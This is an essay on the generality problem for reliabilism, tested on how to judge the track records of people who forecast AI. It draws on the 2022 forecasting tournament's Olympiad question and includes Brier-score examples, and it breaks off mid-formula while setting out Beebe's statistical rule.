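# The generality problem for reliabilism and the reliability of people who forecast AI

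## Reliabilism and the question of which type to measure

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. These theories hold that a belief's status as justified or as knowledge depends on how it was formed, and in particular on how often that way of forming beliefs leads to the truth. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed the best-known version, process reliabilism, in 1979 as an account of justified belief. One of the longest-running debates about it concerns a gap in the theory, which is that a success rate always belongs to a class of cases, and any belief falls into many classes. The same problem arises for anyone who asks how reliable a forecaster is. For example, the records of people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) can look strong or weak depending on which questions are counted.

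### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain why people regard some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using terms like "evidence" or "good grounds", which already contain the idea that needs explaining. He looked at what causes beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning produce beliefs that nobody would call justified, while ordinary perception, memory, introspection and sound reasoning produce beliefs that most people would. Goldman thought the difference was that the first group tends to produce false beliefs and the second produces mostly true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process in the person's mind.

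Goldman added a refinement for reasoning and memory, because their results depend on the beliefs they start from. Valid reasoning from false premises will often lead to a false conclusion, even though nothing is wrong with the reasoning. So he required that an inferred belief come from reasoning that usually leads to truths when it starts from truths, and that the starting beliefs themselves be justified.

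On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who thinks she has seen a mountain goat is better justified if she had a good look at it from 30 yards than if she glimpsed it from far away, because people are wrong more often about what they glimpse at a distance. Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable a process has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) states the requirement as a truth-ratio, the share of the beliefs a process produces that are true, which can be less than 1 but should presumably be well above one half.

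Goldman also did not require that the believer know any of this. On his view, a belief can be justified even if the believer has forgotten the original evidence and cannot defend it. Similarly, a forecaster may be reliable without being able to explain how she does it, and a fluent explanation does not make up for a low success rate.

### Tokens, types and the generality problem

Suppose a man looks out of his window one Tuesday morning and concludes that it is raining. That single episode is a process token. It happens once and his conclusion is either right or wrong, so it has no success rate. Judging the weather by looking out of a window is a process type. People do it repeatedly, so it can have what Goldman called a statistical property, such as "producing truth 80% of the time". Process reliabilism therefore has to judge the man's belief by the reliability of some type to which his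 token belongs.

*The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012) gives an example of a belief that fits several types with different success rates. In 2012, someone reads in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is the president, and believes it on that basis. The reader is believing something because it appeared in *The Onion*, which is a terrible way to form beliefs. The reader is also believing something because it appeared in a newspaper, which is a rather good way, and coming to believe that Obama is the president, which in 2012 could hardly go wrong. Whether the belief comes out justified depends entirely on which description's success rate one looks up.

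The generality problem is to say, without arbitrariness, which of a token process's many types determines its reliability. Goldman noticed the problem himself in 1979. He pointed out that a type with only one member is bound to be completely reliable or completely unreliable, so a lucky guess would count as the output of a completely reliable process. Philosophers now call this the single-case problem. The opposite difficulty, the no-distinction problem, arises when the type is so wide ("using one's eyes", say) that careful and careless beliefs receive the same score. Goldman thought that we ordinarily classify processes broadly, but he admitted that he could not state the principle by which we do so.

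Feldman (1985), in *Reliability and Justification*, turned this admission into an objection, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, pressed it hardest. In their example, a woman named Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. She formed her belief by vision, but also by relying on the shape of a leaf, and by classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. People who try to identify trees through solid obstructions usually fail. Conee and Feldman argue that until the reliabilist specifies the relevant type, the theory is "radically incomplete" and has no consequences for any particular belief. They also insist that a general rule determine the type, because anyone who chooses it case by case can pick the one that gives the verdict they already wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia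 of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* reports that no solution has won wide acceptance.

In one of his later replies, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman argues that the generality problem is not specific to belief. His example is Geraldine, who practises basketball shots in her local gym and sinks more than 80% of them while her friend Henry watches. Henry cannot describe her technique in any detail, yet he seems entitled to conclude that it is reliable. That seems right if he only wants to predict her next shot in the same gym. If he has to decide whether to pick her for a match, with defenders and a crowd, he needs to know whether her practice record is the right one to use. The reply somewhat weakens the objection to reliabilism, because everyone who judges reliability faces the same problem, but it does little to help Henry decide.

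### Experts and their domains

Goldman extended his concern with truth from beliefs to the people who hold them. In *Experts* (2001) and *Expertise* (2016), he defined an expert by what the person gets right, whatever their reputation. In the later paper's simplest version, someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they have more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people do. A fuller version adds that the number of true beliefs must be substantial in absolute terms. Otherwise an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet, and knows three facts about it, would be an expert on it merely because nobody else has heard of it. The earlier paper also requires that an expert be able to use what they know to reach true answers to new questions, a condition that matters a good deal for forecasting.

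Goldman admits that he cannot say how many truths are enough, or exactly who "most people" are. The best physician of the eighth century was presumably an expert, although an average doctor today has far fewer false beliefs about medicine. Goldman mostly takes D as given, but D is a class of questions, and someone has to decide which questions it includes.

An invented example shows how much the choice of type can matter. Ruth and Omar each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about the future. Ninety concern politics and economics, and ten concern AI. Six of the AI questions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score AI systems. The other four are about matters such as how much companies will spend. Suppose most people would get about 65% right in every class of question.

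| Domain D | Ruth | Omar | Expert by Goldman's simple definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 76 right (76%) | 62 right (62%) | Ruth |
| The 10 AI questions | 4 right (40%) | 8 right (80%) | Omar |
| The 6 AI benchmark questions | 1 right (17%) | 6 right (100%) | Omar |
| The 4 other AI questions | 3 right (75%) | 2 right (50%) | Ruth |

Only D changes from row to row, yet the title of expert passes from Ruth to Omar and back. Goldman tolerates a milder vagueness elsewhere, about where to set the pass mark. Raising it from 65% to 70% would not change the order of Ruth and Omar in any row, but changing D can reverse it. Always choosing the narrowest domain does not solve the problem, because a lead of one question out of four, as in the last row, may be just luck.

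The parallel with process types is close but not exact. A domain sorts questions by subject, whereas a process type can also sort beliefs by method, so "careful extrapolation from past data" might be a type that includes beliefs from every row of the table. Goldman's simple definition also ignores how a person came by her true beliefs, and he grants that a lucky guesser could satisfy it. Either way, a success rate has to be measured over a specified class, and the description of that class should include dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Matthew Frise's objection that trusting the weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, so "trusting the forecast" has no single success rate until someone specifies a time.

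### Scoring a probability

Counting right and wrong answers is too crude for most forecasts, because forecasters state probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is not proved wrong if it doesn't happen. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier 1950), written at the United States Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *x*)² over all the questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

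Suppose Ruth and Omar each forecast whether a certain government will fall this year, which it does, and whether an AI system will reach a certain benchmark score this year, which none does. Ruth gives these events probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her Brier score, the average of the two, is 0.065. Omar gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, so his squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01 and his Brier score is 0.085. Lower is better, so Ruth is the better forecaster over the pair, but Omar is much better on the AI question alone. A Brier score is more refined than a count of right answers, but we still have to choose which class of questions to score.

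Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability *q* and announces *p*. She expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only if she announces what she really thinks, so she does best by being honest. She cannot change the second term, which depends on how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a one-in-twenty chance. A mediocre forecaster who answers only near-certain questions will therefore have a better average score than a brilliant one who answers only hard questions. Raw Brier scores are hard to compare unless the forecasters answered the same questions.

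The squaring also makes the penalty for a surprise large. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance scores 0.9025 if it happens and only 0.0025 if it does not. When a class holds few questions, one surprise can determine which forecaster scores better.

### Superforecasters, domain experts and a mathematics medal

Brier scores were used to select one of the two groups whose views on AI come up repeatedly in this subject. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, took its forecasts from volunteers around the world. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, some of whose authors belonged to that team, gives examples of the questions, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and whether the gap between Spanish and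 German bond yields would widen. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, thousands of people made more than a million forecasts in the programme, on hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military questions that typically had an answer within 12 months.

Superforecasters are the people with the best scores in tournaments of this kind. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes them as a minority defined by their results, about 1.5% of a self-selected group of volunteers. Writing about expertise in 2016, Goldman accepted that some people become superforecasters but thought their lead over others was relatively modest. The title therefore reflects a success rate on a class of questions, mostly about short-range politics and economics.

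Domain experts are people with professional knowledge of the subject of the forecast, such as AI researchers, and they need no forecasting record to be called experts. In his 2001 paper, Goldman treats degrees and posts as evidence that other specialists have found someone competent, which a layperson can use when choosing whom to trust. He treats a track record as a separate kind of evidence. He also allows for a weak sense of "expert", in which a person can know a field's evidence and arguments well but be largely wrong about its main questions. An AI researcher who understands current systems thoroughly but has a poor sense of where they will be in five years would be an expert in this sense.

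In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions about dangers to humanity and about nearer developments, and gave them four months to argue (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically coming from university departments, research laboratories and think tanks. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and the domain experts had given that outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters had.

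A planner who wants to know what AI will be like in the 2030s has to decide which of the two groups to trust, since they disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats evidence about which kinds of forecaster best predict AI progress as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. The Olympiad result seems to favour the domain experts, but it is one question, and the superforecasters earned their name on hundreds. Nobody yet has a record on the 2030s, so the planner will have to choose some other class of questions from which to take a success rate.

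## Listing the types that one AI forecast belongs to

A planner who wants to use the right success rate needs a list of the types a forecast belongs to. The Olympiad forecast from the 2022 tournament is a convenient example because it is simple and its outcome is known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. A planner can sort the superforecasters' forecast in at least six ways: by subject, by horizon, by the format of the answer, by whether it comes from one person or a group, by method and by period.

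### Six ways of sorting the forecast

The forecast's narrowest obvious subject is mathematics benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute groups the Olympiad question with three others about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and the reading of long passages. Mathematics benchmarks are part of AI capabilities, which are part of AI as a whole, then of technology, then of world events, so the forecast belongs to all five classes. The subject can also be narrowed further. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made his own Olympiad forecast in November 2021. When he restated it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he described it as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, presumably automated theorem proving. His forecast can therefore be classed as an AI researcher's forecast about AI or as an outsider's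 forecast about that narrower field.

Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's long-range AI forecasts with the institute, so the horizon was a little under three years. That is longer than the year or less of most questions on which superforecasters earned their title, and much shorter than the horizon of the tournament's questions about 2050 and 2100. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suspects that people who forecast over months learn habits, such as expecting little change, that mislead them over decades. He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then someone who always says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. In Brier scores, the 2% forecaster is penalised 0.0004 in each quiet year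 and the 0% forecaster nothing. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, their averages are 0.0196 and 0.0200, so the 2% forecaster takes the lead only in that year.

As for format, the organisers asked for the year in which an AI would win gold, and the 2.3% is the weight those answers gave to what happened. Elsewhere in the tournament, people gave a probability for each of several dates. Questions about "when" are awkward to score because they close only when the event happens. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the question would still be open, and people who expected a long wait would have got no credit unless someone had scored the fact that it hadn't happened yet. Small differences in wording matter too. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is a question on a public forecasting site about nearly the same event. But OpenAI and Google won gold with unreleased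 experimental models, so the July 2025 result settled the tournament's question but not this one.

The 2.3% is also a group's forecast. Combining forecasts, for example by taking the median, is a procedure with its own success rate. Across the whole tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found medians much more accurate than individual forecasts, by roughly one standard deviation. A good record for a group's median is therefore weak evidence about any one member.

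Method is harder to identify, because people rarely write down how they reached a number. Hadshar quotes team notes on the tournament's longer-range AI questions, which describe some members projecting from the last year or two of impressive models. Others took a longer view, in which optimists had been wrong about AI for some 75 years. They were arguing from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. A forecaster can also reason from how the systems work and what the task demands. Christiano did this for the Olympiad, since he thought there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He looked up past problems and medal thresholds and noticed that an AI would have four chances of getting an easy set, one in each contest from 2022 to 2025. He gave an 8% chance of a gold medal and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk theorist he was arguing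 with, put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

The last axis is the period in which the forecast was made. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecast belongs to the types "forecasts from 2022", "forecasts before ChatGPT" and "AI forecasts from any period".

Even this rough scheme gives 160 types. The forecast falls under five subjects, and on each of the other five axes one can either specify where the forecast sits or ignore the axis, which gives 5 × 2⁵ combinations. Anyone could add more axes, and Conee and Feldman say that the number of types is unlimited. The types also can't all be ordered from wide to narrow. "Short-range AI questions" and "forecasts by extrapolation" overlap without either containing the other, so advice to pick the narrower one would not help. The summary of the generality problem at PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, uses an example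 in which the types can be ordered this way: visual perception, visual perception in good conditions, and visual perception in good conditions at this very place and time.

### Typing the process and typing the question

A forecast's method describes the process that produced it, which is what process reliabilism evaluates. Its subject, horizon and format describe the question it answers, and Goldman's domains of expertise are classes of questions.

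In 1979 Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant process types are content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs on any topic. Otherwise "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a perfectly reliable process if the Pope happened to be infallible, and Goldman did not think that this alone would justify the believer. Under this restriction, "extrapolating a trend" can be a process type but "extrapolating a trend in benchmark scores" cannot. Conee and Feldman point out that sorting only by what people believe also fails, because people can hold the same belief on good or bad grounds. Two people could both forecast 8% for the Olympiad, one after spending a day with past papers and the other on a hunch.

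An invented forecaster, Lena, shows how much the two kinds of type can differ. She has made 100 forecasts, half about benchmark scores and half about public opinion on AI. For each one, she either extended a trend or reasoned from causes. A forecast counts as right if it falls within an agreed margin of the actual result.

| | Benchmark scores | Public opinion | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
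| Reasoning from causes | 5 of 10 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Both methods | 37 of 50 (74%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

Suppose Lena now forecasts an opinion poll by extending a trend. Her record is 72% with this method and 64% on public opinion, but only 40% when she uses this method on public opinion. The 72% and 64% overstate her reliability here because she usually uses each method where it works. Her 64% partly reflects her skill at choosing a method, so it is a sensible figure for someone who knows only that she will forecast a poll. Someone who knows that she extended a trend should expect worse, although the ten cases behind the 40% are too few to say how much worse.

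Real forecasters seem to vary in this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the year ahead. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many of those who explained their revenue forecasts had extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, but even tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median was 20 points too low, which Epoch AI suspects was partly because people had not extrapolated the trend. So extrapolation seems to have worked better for these forecasters on benchmarks than on revenue,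 though only a few dozen of the 421 explained their forecasts.

The survey's one question about public opinion went against the pattern I invented for Lena's record. Respondents forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%, so repeating the old figure would have beaten the median. Some of the people who overshot most had reasoned from causes, such as job losses that would alarm the public. Opinion can stay still for years and then jump, so one quiet year is weak evidence about which method is better for polls.

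### Where a process begins and ends

Weatherson argues that it can be unclear which episode of thinking to classify, as well as which type it belongs to. He compares a belief to the end of a journey. When a man from Michigan reaches a friend's apartment in New York, his last step completes a walk from the subway, a trip from the airport and a journey from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at catching planes, the walk is a reliable process and the whole journey is not. Weatherson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the arrival was reliable, because only a process with a stated starting point can be. A belief also ends several processes of different lengths, and he calls the problem of choosing among them the temporal generality problem.

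Choosing the right type might seem to solve this problem too. Suppose someone hears an astrologer say that Napoleon will win the 2013 presidential election, believes it, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction looks reliable on its own. Weatherson replies that its proper type is "deducing things from a belief formed unreliably", which is a bad process, so the short version of the process counts as bad, like the long one.

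Weatherson does not think this works in every case. Suppose a woman reads an accurate thermometer but has no evidence that it is accurate. She believes that it reads 19 degrees, then that the temperature is 19 degrees, and deduces that the thermometer is right. Each step is reliable, but the whole sequence is not, because it checks the thermometer by trusting it. If reliable processes produce justified beliefs and unreliable ones produce unjustified beliefs, her conclusion is both justified and unjustified. Calling the final deduction unreliable would avoid the contradiction, but it is an ordinary deduction from well-founded beliefs, and he doubts that anyone can find a natural type that makes it unreliable.

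Goldman had already rejected the view that only the last stage matters, which he called "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism". He held that a belief counts as knowledge only if its entire history is sound. But he counted only events inside the believer's nervous system, with some hesitation. Forecasters often borrow from other people, so it matters where the process begins. One tournament team wrote that it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question at length, such as the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. If the process starts when a team member reads Cotra's estimate, its type is something like "deferring to a careful specialist". If the process starts with Cotra's own calculations, its reliability depends on her model.

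The same uncertainty arises when a forecaster changes method after a failure. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold, he would treat it as evidence that his error bars were too narrow, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. AI systems later won gold. Suppose he has used wider error bars ever since. If his present process began when he adopted them, the Olympiad miss belongs to a method he no longer uses, and the new method started with no record. If his present process is one long process of forecasting, checking and correcting, the miss still counts against him.

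Neither answer works as a general rule. If forecasters could start a new record whenever they announced a new method, they could discard every failure and leave no record to assess. But never allowing a new record would hold them to the mistakes of methods they dropped years ago. It seems fairer to ask what changed. Wider error bars would not alter how Christiano judges which mathematics problems are hard for machines, so his old record is still evidence about that judgement, though weaker evidence about the width of his ranges. It also helps that he committed himself before he knew the result. Testing a new method on old questions would be more direct, but it only works if the forecaster does not know the answers, and Sempere calls the existing tools for this kind of "past-casting" imperfect.

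Sorting forecasts by the domain of the question avoids part of the difficulty, because the domain stays the same when the forecaster's method changes. The forecaster's record still needs dates, because people gain and lose expertise, as Anna-Maria Eder and Peter Brössel point out in their survey of the philosophy of experts.

### AI benchmarks, AI futures and technology forecasting

Three question types are the most common candidates for the reference class for judging a person who forecasts AI. People use the names of these types loosely, so each needs a working definition.

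| Class | Working definition | Two sample questions | A borderline question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | The answer is a score, or a pass mark, that an AI system reaches on a fixed set of tasks | The best score on MATH by a given date; the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | When will an AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad? |
| AI futures | The answer concerns what AI can do in general, or its effects on the world, and no single test score supplies it | Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists? What will three leading AI companies earn? | When will one AI system pass a set of four different tests? |
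| Technology forecasting | The answer concerns the performance, cost or spread of any technology, including AI | The cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024; the carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air in 2024 | What share of American GDP will software and information services make up in 2030? |

The Olympiad is a borderline member of the benchmark class because its problems are new every year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the result partly to which problems were set. The AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and those five were no harder than problems that AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had managed. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, the same systems might have missed gold. The companies also ran the test themselves, and Scientific American's *AI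 Took on the Math Olympiad* describes their version as a computerised approximation of the exam. It still seems right to count the Olympiad as a benchmark, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, because its format and the standard for a gold medal are fairly stable from year to year.

The question about four tests comes from the 2022 tournament. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The question fits better under AI futures than under benchmarks, because no single score settles it and the organisers were using the tests as a stand-in for advanced AI, though parts of it are plainly benchmarks. The question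 about GDP appears in an AI forecasting tournament at Metaculus, although GDP could rise because of ordinary software. A similar but harder case is whether a catastrophe caused by AI belongs with AI or with geopolitics.

The classes overlap. Every benchmark question is also a question about technology, so the Olympiad forecast counts towards a forecaster's record in both classes. AI futures falls partly outside technology forecasting because it includes questions such as what the public thinks of AI. Its definition also sets no time horizon, so it covers both the revenue question, which closed within a year and has a score, and Bostrom's forecast, which can't be judged until 2030. A forecaster can therefore have a record on AI futures but none on the distant ones.

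## Philosophers' rules for choosing the relevant type

The Olympiad forecast belongs to at least 160 types, and the planner needs a reason to judge its reliability by one of them rather than another. Reliabilists have proposed several rules for choosing the type, since their theory needs a relevant type for every belief. Most of these rules apply to beliefs that are true or false, so they don't apply directly to the superforecasters' 2.3% probability. But anyone who gave so low a probability in October 2022 more or less believed that no AI would win gold by July 2025, and that belief was false.

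### What a rule has to do

Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. The first is that it be principled, meaning that it must give a general rule. They compare "the relevant type" of a process with "the suitable type" of horse in a theory about why horses win races. If someone decides what makes a horse suitable only after seeing which one won, the theory explains nothing. A commentator who heard in July 2025 that AI had won gold, and then declared benchmark questions the proper test of an AI forecaster, would be making the same mistake, because they would already know that the domain experts had done better on that question.

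The rule must also give sensible verdicts: the types it picks should be reliable roughly when the resulting beliefs seem justified. And it must keep to the spirit of reliabilism by judging beliefs on the reliability of the process, without building any other judgement of quality into the description of the type. Conee and Feldman imagine a theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". It would get most cases right, but it is a theory about evidence, not reliability. Sorting AI forecasts into sensible and silly ones would have the same fault. The rule may be vague, or vary with context, as long as it picks a type whenever there is a definite fact about whether the belief is justified.

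A rule can fail to give sensible verdicts by picking types that are too narrow. For example, the type "superforecasters' median forecasts, closed in October 2022, of when an AI would win gold at the Olympiad" has one member, which turned out wrong, so its truth-ratio is 0. If every relevant type had only one member, all true beliefs would be justified and all false ones unjustified. This is called the single-case problem. The planner would learn who was right about the Olympiad, which is already public, but not whom to trust next.

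The type "forecasts about AI" runs into the no-distinction problem. It gives Christiano's carefully reasoned 8% the same reliability as an 8% that a bored participant might enter just to finish a questionnaire.

Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, thinks that the single-case problem comes from a mistake about what reliability is. He treats reliability as a disposition, so a new thermometer may be perfectly reliable although nobody has used it yet. To call a type of process reliable is to claim that it would yield mostly true beliefs over a suitable range of cases, whether or not those cases ever come up. Alston wants the range to be large, varied in difficulty and made up of situations that people typically encounter. So a type with one member can have a reliability of 60%, even if that member produces a false belief.

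This seems right, but it gives the planner little guidance. Alston accepts that counting results is the most direct way to find out how reliable something is, and the narrowest type has only one result to count.

### Psychological kinds and algorithms

Alston bases his own rule on psychology. He argues that whenever someone forms a belief, a mental function turns certain features of the input into a belief with a certain content. The relevant type consists of all the episodes, actual or possible, in which that function operates. For example, someone who knows that Jim will come to the party if he is well, and that Jim is well, concludes that Jim will come. The function here is a familiar rule of inference, and the type is reasoning by that rule. The day of the week isn't part of the type, because it does nothing to produce the belief.

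Suppose a tournament participant thought about the Olympiad the way some teams thought about longer-range questions, by recalling how often optimists had been wrong about AI. The function takes a history of failed predictions and produces the belief that the next one will fail too. The relevant type is then something like "expecting a prediction to fail because earlier ones of its kind failed".

The phrase "of its kind" leaves open which kind is relevant, and this is the generality problem. Conee and Feldman argue that functions of this sort nest inside one another. When Smith sees the maple, one function leads from exactly that leaf shape to "maple", a broader one from a range of similar shapes to "maple", and a still broader one from many shapes to many species. All of them operate in the same episode. A pot of water coming to the boil at sea level is likewise a case of boiling water at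 that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid, and physics does not single out one of these as the real one. The participant's habit could be distrust of predictions about mathematical AI, about AI, or about new technology in general, and these habits have different success rates.

Alston also suggests taking the function to be maximally specific, so that any difference in the input that affects the belief creates a different type. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of two people who identify an elm from the tiny notches on the edge of a leaf. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine and believes that nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves like that, so on the maximally specific typing both beliefs come from perfectly reliable types, despite Jones's numerology.

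Jack Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), defines types at the level of detail psychologists already use. They distinguish processes by algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. A child who multiplies 14 by 12 digit by digit, a computer that adds up twelve 14s and a clerk who looks up the answer in a table all compute the same function with different algorithms. Psychologists have grounds for thinking that people recognise faces by a different process from other objects, but none thinks that recognising a ukulele takes a different process from recognising a candle. This limits how narrow the types can be.

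Two people can use the same algorithm with different success if one is drunk or in bad light. Lyons therefore adds parameters to the algorithm when defining the relevant type. Parameters are general psychological variables, such as attention or mood, that affect processing across many inputs. On this account, two episodes belong to the same relevant type if they share the complete algorithm and the values of every parameter that makes a causal difference.

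For the Olympiad forecast, this might give the type "recalling past cases, estimating a frequency and adjusting it for recent news, with this much attention and this many cases in mind". AI does not appear in that description, so unless the mind handles AI questions by a separate procedure, a superforecaster who forecasts elections and benchmarks the same way uses one type of process for both. Her record on hundreds of resolved political questions then counts towards the reliability of her Olympiad forecast.

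That looks like good news for the superforecasters, but Lyons also holds that a process is reliable only relative to an environment. He asks what we should say of a process that yields mostly true beliefs beside certain rocks but not a few feet away, and he deliberately leaves the answer open. The environment matters a great deal in forecasting, where a habit of making only small adjustments to past frequencies may work well for predicting whether governments will fall and badly for predicting benchmark scores that climb fast. Lyons defends his theory by arguing that classifying processes and classifying environments are separate problems, and that reliabilists can make progress on one without the other. That is a fair defence, but the planner wanted to know whether a record in politics carries over to AI, which is a question about environments.

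Lyons's rule is also hard to apply in practice. Lyons leaves the list of algorithms to cognitive psychology, which has no agreed inventory of the ways people predict when technical milestones will be reached. And the organisers calculated the 2.3% for a group, so no individual's cognitive algorithm produced it.

In *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem*, Miracchi (2017) proposes that the relevant type depends on how a person formed her degree of confidence in what she believes. This rule seems well suited to forecasters, who mainly produce degrees of confidence. For Christiano, the type would be something like "setting a probability by comparing past problems with what machines can do". Miracchi argues that the rule also solves Weatherson's problem about where a process begins. The rule rightly excludes details that had no influence on the probability, such as the website where Christiano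 posted it. But we can describe his method in more or less detail, and a wide description includes his forecasts about other technologies while a narrow one includes only those about mathematics.

### Pairs of content and evidence

In 2006 Juan Comesaña proposed a rule that does not depend on discoveries in psychology. The relevant type is "forming the belief that *p* on the basis of evidence *e*", where *p* is what the person believes and *e* is the evidence she actually relied on. Comesaña argues that reliabilists can use the idea of basing a belief on evidence, though it may look like a departure from reliabilism, because every adequate theory of knowledge needs it. In *Reliabilism, the generality problem, and the basing relation* (2019), Demircioğlu denies that basing is enough to solve the problem.

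For the Olympiad, the rule gives the type "believing that no AI will win gold by July 2025, on the basis of what this forecaster relied on in October 2022". It separates Christiano from the bored participant, because they relied on different evidence. But it also fixes the content of the belief, which causes trouble when the truth of that content does not vary. Jonathan Matheson makes this objection in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015), using beliefs such as the inverse-square law of gravity. Because the law is true everywhere, everyone who believes it because of a dream is right, and the dreamer's type is perfectly reliable.

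A dated forecast raises the same problem in reverse. The belief that no AI would win gold by July 2025 was false, so in the actual world everyone who held it was wrong, whether their evidence was good or bad. The type's reliability can be above zero only if we count other ways the years from 2022 to 2025 might have gone, and nobody has a record of those.

In a 2019 *Synthese* article, Jeffrey Tolly keeps the pairs but drops the assumption that each belief has only one relevant type. On his view, a belief counts as knowledge only if the process that produced it is reliable for several pairs of content and evidence, some described narrowly and others more broadly. In one of his cases, Jim recognizes a particular shade of orange correctly but is very bad at recognizing violet. If 80% of the things on Jim's planet are violet, his trouble with violet counts against him even when he is looking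 at something orange, because he could easily have been looking at something violet. It does not count against him if violet things are rare.

For the Olympiad, Comesaña would choose the narrowest pair. A broader one might be "believing that AI will miss a given score by a given date, on the basis of recent results", and the forecaster's record on the tournament's other benchmark questions would then count towards their reliability. This seems sensible, because someone who was right about the Olympiad and wrong about every related question was probably lucky.

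The result depends on how similar a pair must be to count, which Tolly leaves open. He suggests that the answer might vary with context, or with what the person needs to understand to use the evidence. He replies to critics that other respectable theories have the same gap. Many philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and think in certain ways in similar situations, and nobody rejects this account merely because "similar" lacks a full definition. This defends the theory well, but a planner would still have to decide whether revenue questions are similar enough to the Olympiad to count.

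These views combine reliabilism with evidentialism, the theory that justification depends on the believer's evidence. In the latest survey of the field, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) calls this strategy a promising response to reliabilism's well-known problems and pays particular attention to the recent hybrids.

### Statistically uniform classes

James Beebe's rule of 2004 comes closest to what a statistician would do. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set it out in two steps. In the first, Beebe keeps only types whose members all solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic architecture. In the second, he looks for features that change the success rate. A feature *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

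P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*).

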